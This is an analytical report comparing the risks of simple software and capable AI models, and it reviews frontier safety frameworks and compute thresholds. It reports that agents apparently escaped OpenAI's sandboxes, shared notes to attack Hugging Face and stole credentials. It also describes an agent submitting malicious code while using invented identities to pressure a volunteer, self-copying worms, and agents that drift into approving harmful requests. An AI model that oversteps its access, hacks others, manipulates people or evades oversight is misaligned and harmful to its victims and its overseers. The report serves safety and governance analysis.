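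OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to investigate. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had worked together on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board gave the agents a shared memory, so one agent could use what another had discovered without any change to the model's weights. The notes that small models left for later copies in Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way.

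Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates from Hugging Face's report. The agents' first recorded action was on 9 July. They entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. By then they had taken 17,613 recorded actions, an average of two or three a minute.

OpenAI didn't realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch to ask about the effects. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen passwords and keys and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

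Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, though similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. How the incident happened matters more than its consequences. In the uplift formula, harm requires a willing person, and few skilled attackers are willing because they fear arrest or retaliation. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so the deterrents that restrain states and criminals did not apply.

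It is unclear how much the attack depended on exceptional skill. Finding a new flaw in Artifactory required considerable ability, and an internal research model did most of the work. But CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that this model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training had emphasised persistence and working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and it later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Hundreds of persistent agents sharing what they learn can evidently do things that a single run of a similar model can't, much as the Toronto worm's copies made up for one another's failures.

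METR and Redwood examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so most of what is publicly known about the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the agents were most dangerous before release, when those guardrails were off.

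AISI also reviewed 122 runs of seven models in its own tests and found 19 actions outside the task in 10 of the runs, according to DataCentreNews UK. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented online identities to support it and put pressure on the volunteer who decided what to accept. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. In later simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

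## Which class does more harm, and how much more it could do

In recorded incidents, simple software has done far more damage than capable models. The table lists the main cases by date, with the two involving capable models at the end. The Toronto worm never left its test network.

| Case | Speed | Reach | Cost | What adapted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Hours | About 6,000 machines (a rough guess) | $200 to over $53,000 per site | Nothing | Programmers circulated fixes |
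| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled every 37 minutes | 359,000 machines | No reliable figure | Nothing | A built-in shut-off, then patches |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 machines | No reliable figure | Nothing | Networks blocked its traffic |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | Minutes | Index futures and over 300 shares and funds | No agreed figure | A selling rule that followed trading volume | A five-second pause |
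| Book about flies, 2011 | Rose 27% a day | One title | Almost none | Two fixed pricing rules | One seller reset its price |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm, 154 stocks | Over $460 million | Nothing | Knight stopped the program |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Doubled every 1.2 hours | 230,000 machines | About $1 billion | Nothing | A researcher registered a web address |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours | Perhaps 670,000 machines | About $10 billion | Nothing | Its own design limited its spread |
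| German petrol stations, from 2017 | About a year | About a fifth of stations | Up to 3 cents a litre | Pricing software that may have learned | No known end |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | As fast as developers installed packages | Over 500 packages | No estimate | Nothing in the worm | GitHub removed the packages |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Half an hour | Many exchanges | Up to $19 billion, probably overstated | Selling rules that followed the price | Partly, funds that took over failing positions |
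| Toronto worm, 2026 | Three machines a day | 20 of 33 test machines | None | A small model's reasoning | The test ended |
| AI-run espionage, 2025 | Often several requests a second at its peak | About 30 organisations | No estimate | A frontier model's reasoning | Anthropic closed the accounts |
| OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026 | Two or three actions a minute for four days | Hugging Face | Limited | Reasoning and shared notes | Hugging Face cut off access |

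Fixed programs are fast because their steps are set in advance. Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes, while the quickest run by a frontier model against the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network took more than five hours. Capable models save attackers time earlier, while they are looking for a way in. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. These exploits need the victim to click once, so they would not suit a worm like WannaCry, but they cost far less than a year of work by NSA analysts.

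Simple software has also reached more victims, because one exploit works on every machine with the same flaw and copying it takes no extra work. Capable agents have so far worked through their targets a few at a time. Most of the simple cases ended when somebody found an easy countermeasure that worked everywhere, such as registering a web address or briefly pausing trading. Anthropic could end the espionage campaign by closing accounts, but a company can do this only when the model runs on its own servers.

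The two classes have similar worst plausible outcomes for computer worms. GovAI put the worst case for the 2017 worms near $100 billion, and its range for a severe worm released today is $10 billion to $150 billion. These figures are similar because the damage depends mostly on how many machines share a flaw. Better models would make such a worm more likely but not much worse. The classes differ most in biology, where the possible loss is measured in lives. The World Health Organization put excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19 at about 15 million, and no simple program in the table could do anything comparable.

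### Control and coupling

The harm in these cases is only weakly related to the software's capability. The two book-pricing rules formed a runaway loop but harmed nobody, because nothing depended on the price of that book. The 2010 selling program was about as simple, but it was connected to the world's largest stock market.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general account of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ, a US agency for healthcare research, describes a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, a process has to finish within a certain time once it starts, so people have little chance to step in. When a system has both properties, small failures combine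 in unplanned ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because he thought no amount of care could rule them out.

The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* charts systems by these two properties. Nuclear plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and assembly lines are simple and loosely coupled. The five-second pause in Chicago worked by briefly loosening the coupling, and the three-day wait before GitHub's update tool proposes a new package works the same way.

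The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX is the deadliest example. Its engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS read a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the tail for up to about ten seconds. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on their controls, MCAS waited five seconds and tilted the tail again if the reading was still high.

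On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, was a low-capability adaptive system, since it acted without approval and responded to feedback by a fixed rule, much like a thermostat. It contributed to 346 deaths because it controlled the tail of an aircraft near the ground. The Lion Air plane that crashed had the same fault on its previous flight but landed safely because the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail. Boeing's later fix made the software only slightly more sophisticated. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of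 attack rises too high, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract.

These crashes are better evidence about coupling than about complexity. A bad sensor and a design that relied on it amount to a fairly ordinary component failure, although a burst of conflicting warnings made it harder for the crews to understand. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he called accidents inevitable without saying when they would happen. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents, but no number of safe years can disprove the theory.

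Skill can also change what a system controls. Boeing gave MCAS control of the aircraft's tail, whereas OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without being given access. Control and coupling explain the severity of harm much better than skill does when software stays where its owner put it, but skill partly determines what software will control if it can break into other systems.

### Whether catastrophe needs capability

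People who consider frontier models the greater threat can accept all of this and still point out that simple software has never come close to causing mass death. They can add that people adapt faster than simple programs do. Programmers had fixes for the Morris worm within days, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash.

However, that was 132 days after the first crash. In between, the US aviation regulator estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. People adapt faster than a fixed rule does, but sometimes only after a second disaster.

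Simple software could also cause mass death without any skill if it controlled something already able to cause it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such. The system needed no intelligence to be dangerous, because the nuclear weapons supplied the destructive power. Catastrophe therefore requires either great capability or a connection to an existing means of mass killing. Governments can refuse to make that connection, but a person who used a model to design a pathogen would not need their permission.

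A rough calculation shows why the worst case carries so much weight. Suppose each death counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the figure that US regulators use. The 346 deaths then come to about $3.5 billion. Adding NotPetya, WannaCry and Knight Capital gives roughly $15 billion over the 38 years since the Morris worm, or $0.4 billion a year. Round this up to $1 billion a year to allow for cases without a figure. An attack that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion by the same measure. The increase in its yearly probability that would match all the harm from simple software is

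$1 billion / $100 trillion = 1/100,000

If simple software costs $10 billion a year, the matching probability is one in 10,000. Either probability is too small for any experiment to rule out, including the laboratory trial that found no significant effect of AI on novices.

This calculation explains why a reasonable person might put capable models first even though their recorded harm is small. But it puts any threat first if the imagined loss is large enough, however weak the evidence, and it would also justify worrying about automated early-warning systems. Giving models priority requires some evidence that they are raising the probability of a large loss, such as the finding that non-experts with a frontier model wrote better plans for recovering a virus.

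### How long small models stay weak

The two classes may not stay separate. If small models soon match today's frontier models, a worm will be able to carry skills that now exist only on a few companies' servers. Several groups have measured how long small models take to catch up with frontier models.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. AISI and Barry have both measured hacking skill, Barry in *Open-weight AI models are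 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's data.

| What was compared with the frontier | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
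| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models on hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models on hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests, so the true lag is probably nearer the top of these ranges. Leading companies may also have stronger models they have not released.

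These figures don't quite apply to a worm, because the best open-weight models are very large. Amazon Ergo, the American model in the table, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A separate Epoch AI measurement from August 2025 found that models small enough to fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 (up to about 40 billion parameters) trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) is consistent with that. It found in April 2026 that Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, matched the medium setting of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Qwen3.5 scored higher than GPT-5 on tasks where the model works as an agent, 55 against 46.

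Small models catch up because developers keep getting more out of each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months. If N parameters are needed today, then after t months the number is

N × 2^(−t/3.3)

At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would match today's trillion-parameter model after about 17 months. The trend comes from five benchmarks, and the rate depends on which ones are chosen.

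Factual knowledge doesn't compress into smaller models in this way. A model can derive an answer by reasoning, but it has to store an obscure date or name, and each parameter holds only about 2 to 4 bits of such information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. Artificial Analysis found the same weakness in Qwen3.5, which scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, while GPT-5 scored −10.

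How much protection this gives depends on the task. The Toronto worm filled gaps in its model's knowledge by reading published instructions. A worm with internet access can look up much of what it lacks, but one on an isolated network can't.

Past lags may also be a poor guide to the newest hacking skills. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model for hacking, could not solve the hardest exploit tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if the lag of 6 to 12 months held, a model on one gaming card would have its skills between May and November 2027, though the evidence on hacking makes a later date more likely.

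For systems built on language models, the distinction is therefore temporary only in terms of absolute capability. Small models will still trail the frontier in 2028, but they will probably be able to do things that worry people about frontier models now. Defenders with early access to the best closed models get several months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The argument doesn't apply to other simple software such as MCAS, because a language model wouldn't improve it and its danger never depended on matching more capable systems.

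### What adaptation itself adds

The most costly worms in the table did not adapt, and neither did Knight's faulty router. This counts against treating adaptation as the main source of danger.

Adaptation could make an outbreak last longer, because a single patch or web address would no longer work against every copy. Conficker gives some idea of the effect. Its developers kept changing it, which gained it time, but it did little harm in that time. No self-adapting worm is known to have spread outside a laboratory.

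Duration matters most when the harm per day is small. An overcharge of 1 cent a litre on 10 billion litres of petrol a year costs buyers €100 million annually, or €1 billion over ten years. That is similar to the estimated cost of WannaCry, although the money goes to the sellers and nobody loses any data.

Adaptation also has drawbacks for an attacker. Reasoning about each target made the Toronto worm thousands of times slower than Slammer. A system that responds to feedback also fails when the feedback is wrong, as the fund's program did when it mistook the traders' reselling for real demand. Accidents often cause harm this way, as when MCAS responded to a faulty sensor.

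### Whether small losses can build into a catastrophe

So far, "catastrophe" has meant one large event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view, in which a very powerful AI system abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until an event it could once have survived triggers a collapse.

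She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and economies fragile. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, false stories that people already half believe set off riots during the blackout, and governments can't cooperate well enough to prevent wars.

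Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that they were far less connected than the modern world, where a local failure can quickly become global. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She replies that this complexity is realistic, and that it calls for monitoring warning signs across different sectors. Her reply would be more convincing if she said where the critical threshold lies. She leaves that to later work, and without a threshold almost any setback could count as a step towards collapse.

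Whether losses accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose small disruptions remove 1 percentage point of society's resilience each month, and repairs restore a fraction r of whatever is missing. The missing amount D stops growing when repairs equal new losses, so

r × D = 1, or D = 1/r

The loss levels off at 10 points if people repair 10% of the damage each month, and at 50 if they repair only 2%. A collapse becomes likely if the damage also reduces the repair rate, r, because each loss then makes the next one harder to repair. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on something like this last case.

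Most recorded incidents were repaired quickly. In 2010, index futures nearly recovered within half an hour, and owners fixed about half of the machines vulnerable to Code Red in eleven days. Worm outbreaks also led to better defences, which raise r. Package worms are less reassuring because credentials stolen in one outbreak can help start another. Slow harms such as high prices or lost trust might build up for years without anyone noticing that repair had failed.

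Accumulative risk is therefore a reason to take frequent small losses seriously, but it doesn't show that simple software could end civilisation. Even in Kasirzadeh's story, capable systems cause much of the harm. Some of the earlier damage comes from AI-designed pathogens, and the collapse requires a coordinated attack on three continents' power grids.

### Biases in the record

Simple software has had decades to do harm, while capable models have had only a few years. A comparison of total harm made three years after the Morris worm of 1988 would have shown almost nothing, and NotPetya did not appear until 2017.

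A short record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nearly four years without a catastrophe since GPT-4 are compatible with any p up to about 53%, if we reject only values that would make such a record less than 5% likely. For the 38 years since the Morris worm, the limit is about 8%. Even the longer record of simple software therefore can't rule out an average of one catastrophe every 13 years or so. This calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant, although people have connected far more of the world to software over that time.

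The way people count harm also makes capable models look safer by comparison. When a criminal writes ordinary malware with a model's help, the damage is recorded as ordinary crime, and nobody can say how much of it the model made possible. Simple programs are far more numerous, so their total harm can be large even if each one poses a tiny risk. Estimates of future harm are biased the other way, because governments and companies spend months testing what the newest frontier model could do at its worst, while hardly anybody tests the worst a pricing script or an order router could do in combination with others.

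## What capability thresholds catch and what they let through

Companies spend months testing frontier models partly because their own policies, and now some laws, require it. Nearly all of these rules follow the same sequence. A rule first defines which developers or models it covers and which kinds of risk it addresses. For each risk, the developer then tests whether a model has a dangerous level of skill, called the capability threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. If software is excluded at one step, the later steps don't apply to it.

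A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that now have one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

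### Which models the rules select

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers a smaller model derived from a larger one only if the smaller model's skills have grown unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. The company repeats it if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. It may also check models behind the frontier, but doesn't have to.

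Lawmakers set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a developer's opinion of its own model. Under the EU AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A Code of Practice published in 2025 sets out how developers of such models can meet their duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

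In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with both laws. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is also separate from the documents Anthropic writes for regulators.

| Rule | Listed risks | Scale of harm |
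|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |
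| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | "Severe" harm, and "significant" harm for some risks |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Large-scale effects on the EU's market, health, safety or society |
| SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading human control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident |

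The two OpenAI documents set very different financial thresholds. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, which is ten times the figure in the newer document but no more than a twentieth of the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. Even GovAI's worst case for the 2017 worms, near $100 billion, would fall short of the framework's "hundreds of billions". OpenAI says it set this threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

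### Where a small model falls on the compute scale

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, a model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, as many small models do.

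The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the training text for that family of models at about 36 trillion tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment belongs to a later Qwen generation. If its developer used the same number of tokens, which is an assumption, the estimate is

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

| Model | Estimated operations | Share of the EU line (10²⁵) | Share of the California line (10²⁶) |
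|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to set prices | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
| 27 billion parameters, tokens assumed | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |

The largest of these models used more than half the training compute needed to reach the EU threshold. It would cross that threshold if trained on 62 trillion tokens, and later rounds of training also count towards the total. It would need more than 600 trillion tokens to come under California's law. NotPetya and the selling program of May 2010 involved no training, so no compute threshold could cover them.

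Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. New small models repeatedly outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a model with techniques that use little training compute, such as giving it tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Within a few years, a fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability.

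The densing-law estimate suggests that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.3 months. If the amount of training text stays the same, the training compute needed halves at the same rate. A skill that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take 10²⁴ after 3.3 × log₂10, or about 11, months. The true rate for hacking or self-copying could be quite different.

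*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute thresholds only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it correlates with capability well enough for this purpose. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should base decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself.

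That reply works for frontier models, since a new skill will usually appear first in a model trained with a lot of compute. It doesn't help with a small model that acquires the same skill a year later. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. But the Act reserves that category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, or have an equivalent impact, so a small model that trails the frontier would rarely qualify on its capabilities. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would bring in the 27-billion-parameter model and many harmless ones of similar size, but would still exclude Qwen3-0.6B.

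### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the Preparedness Framework's level.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker.
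- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the event has happened.

The fourth criterion, that a harm be new, does the most to exclude simple software. States could already build a worm like NotPetya in 2017, and markets crashed in minutes in 2010. But a familiar harm can still count as new if different people become able to cause it. A worm that a hobbyist could build alone for a few hundred dollars would qualify, because in 2021 the same worm needed a team and a stolen exploit. This is close to the scenario GovAI studied. Slow harms fail the last criterion. When petrol buyers overpay by 3 cents a litre for years, the harm is not sudden, and a regulator can stop the overcharge whenever it proves the case.

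OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked in version 1 of its Preparedness Framework, after applying the criteria, and said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem, and that the highest level of persuasion in the old version was more than society could handle. The same objection applies to any risk that a developer removes because it looks immature.

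### What happens after a test

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might get around refusals, and gives it the best supporting software available. It runs automated tests first. A group of senior staff then reviews the results, can order a deeper study, and recommends a decision to the company's leaders.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for hacking if it removes an existing bottleneck, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help, and it then needs safeguards before release. The Critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the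 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level.

Anthropic's policy used to imply a similar halt. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026 and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report another of its reasons, which is that a threshold with very burdensome consequences gives a company an incentive never to declare that a model has reached it. The change concerned them at first, but they came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on overall risk. They still object that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

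The thresholds also involve a lot of judgement. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this announcement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

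Small models can weaken these safeguards indirectly. An open-weight model that catches up with the frontier poses its own danger and also gives the leading companies a reason to do less. Google DeepMind may be more willing to release a model if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, since its release would then add little risk. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to stay more protective than that developer.

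### Three cases, stage by stage

| Stage | Worm like NotPetya | Crash like May 2010 | Self-copying model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule select it? | No | No | Below both compute lines, and its developer isn't on METR's list |
| Is the risk listed? | Hacking, if a frontier model helps to build the worm | No | Hacking and loss of control, but replication has no threshold of its own |
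| Would a test detect it? | Only in the model that helped | No, a test of one model can't reproduce a loop among many | It would probably score below the threshold |
| What safeguard follows? | Refusals and monitoring in that model | None | None that its developer could enforce after release |

The rules don't cover a finished worm, but they can make a new one harder to build. GovAI thinks the main obstacle is the exploit, and a model that could find such exploits by itself would probably reach OpenAI's High level for hacking or Google DeepMind's equivalent. The threshold would then restrict the help a worm's author could get from that company's model. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had put hacking under "ongoing assessment" without setting a level, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for its removal from version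 3.0. Anthropic's usage rules and other safeguards still apply to hacking.

The 2010 crash is the clearest case the rules miss, because none of them would count the trading programs involved as AI models. If frontier models did the trading instead, their developers would come under the rules, but a market crash isn't among the listed risks, and an honest sale isn't among the crimes SB 53 lists for models acting without supervision. The EU's Code does ask developers to look for systemic risks beyond its four standard ones, so a careful developer might add market instability. It would still have to test many firms' programs together, and no step in the sequence gives it access to them.

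The small model comes closest to being caught. Its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, isn't among the twelve companies METR lists, so whether the rules apply depends on compute, and the model falls below both thresholds. If OpenAI or Google had made it, they might have given it a quick check. It would probably have passed, because Palisade's servers were easy targets and OpenAI's High level concerns attacks on reasonably hardened ones. SB 53 describes the harm well, since it lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the law applies only to frontier models.

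### How replication lost its threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all give autonomous replication, or self-copying, less prominence in their frameworks than they did at first. METR's 2024 comparison of their policies, the only three that existed at the time, lists it among the threats they covered.

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could replicate and adapt by itself triggered a higher level of safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, which led to more tests and faster preparation but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication at the level it had first considered did not call for the stricter standard.

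The checkpoint measured replication only indirectly. In version 2.2, from 2025, a model reached it by completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic described this as a step towards automated research and other abilities that might need similar attention, such as replication. A weak model could fail this test and still copy itself if an attacker supplied an ordinary installer, as the Toronto researchers did for their worm.

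Version 3.0 removed the checkpoint, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns replication. The changelog gives no reason specific to the checkpoint, but it may have become too easy. It was meant to rule out the higher thresholds for automated research, which it can't do once leading models pass it. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out even the lower of these thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6.

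Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked "model autonomy" as one category. Version 2, released in April 2025, split it into three. OpenAI kept self-improvement on the tracked list because it considered the risk plausible, new and possibly irreversible. It made long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" research categories, which means it studies the threat and develops tests but has set no threshold. OpenAI said the accounts of how these two abilities would cause severe harm were "not yet sufficiently mature", and that both could return to the tracked list. The Frontier Governance Framework again covers part of this subject, under loss of control. One example in its top tier is gaining resources against active countermeasures, but that tier is for a model that outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects.

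Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* began in May 2024 with autonomy as one of four areas. The next version concentrated on misuse and on models that deceive their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Version 3.1 has no level for replication. In April 2026 it added lower levels for "significant" harm, including one for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight, but none for hacking.

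There is a reasonable argument for these changes, since copying does no damage by itself and a replicating model that breaks into well-defended systems would already reach the hacking threshold. The argument is weaker for a model that hacks badly but makes many copies of itself. OpenAI defines its replication category as severe harm achieved without using abilities from the tracked categories. A worm with mediocre hacking skills fits neither category well, because it uses hacking but not at a level that triggers safeguards. Its danger comes from the number of copies, which a score for one model doesn't measure.

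The timing of Anthropic's rewrite was also unlucky, because it took effect about three months before Palisade's chain of copies and eight months before Anthropic's own researchers warned about small models that replicate on household devices.

### When a test goes stale

A test before release measures the model as it is that day, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. It reassesses the model when better techniques appear and requires a new review for a major change in how it offers the model. These provisions depend on somebody at the company making the change or hearing about it. An agent that rewrites its own memory or tools on a customer's computer may change without anyone noticing.

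*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes "misevolution", in which an agent changes itself in ways that make it less safe, although nobody attacked it or intended this. An agent can change its model's weights, its memory of past tasks, the tools it builds or the order in which it works. The paper reports harmful changes of all four types, even in agents built on leading models. In one test, a coding agent based on a large open-weight Qwen model kept and consulted records of its earlier work. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to the model's weights. In another example, a customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, because its records linked refunds with high ratings.

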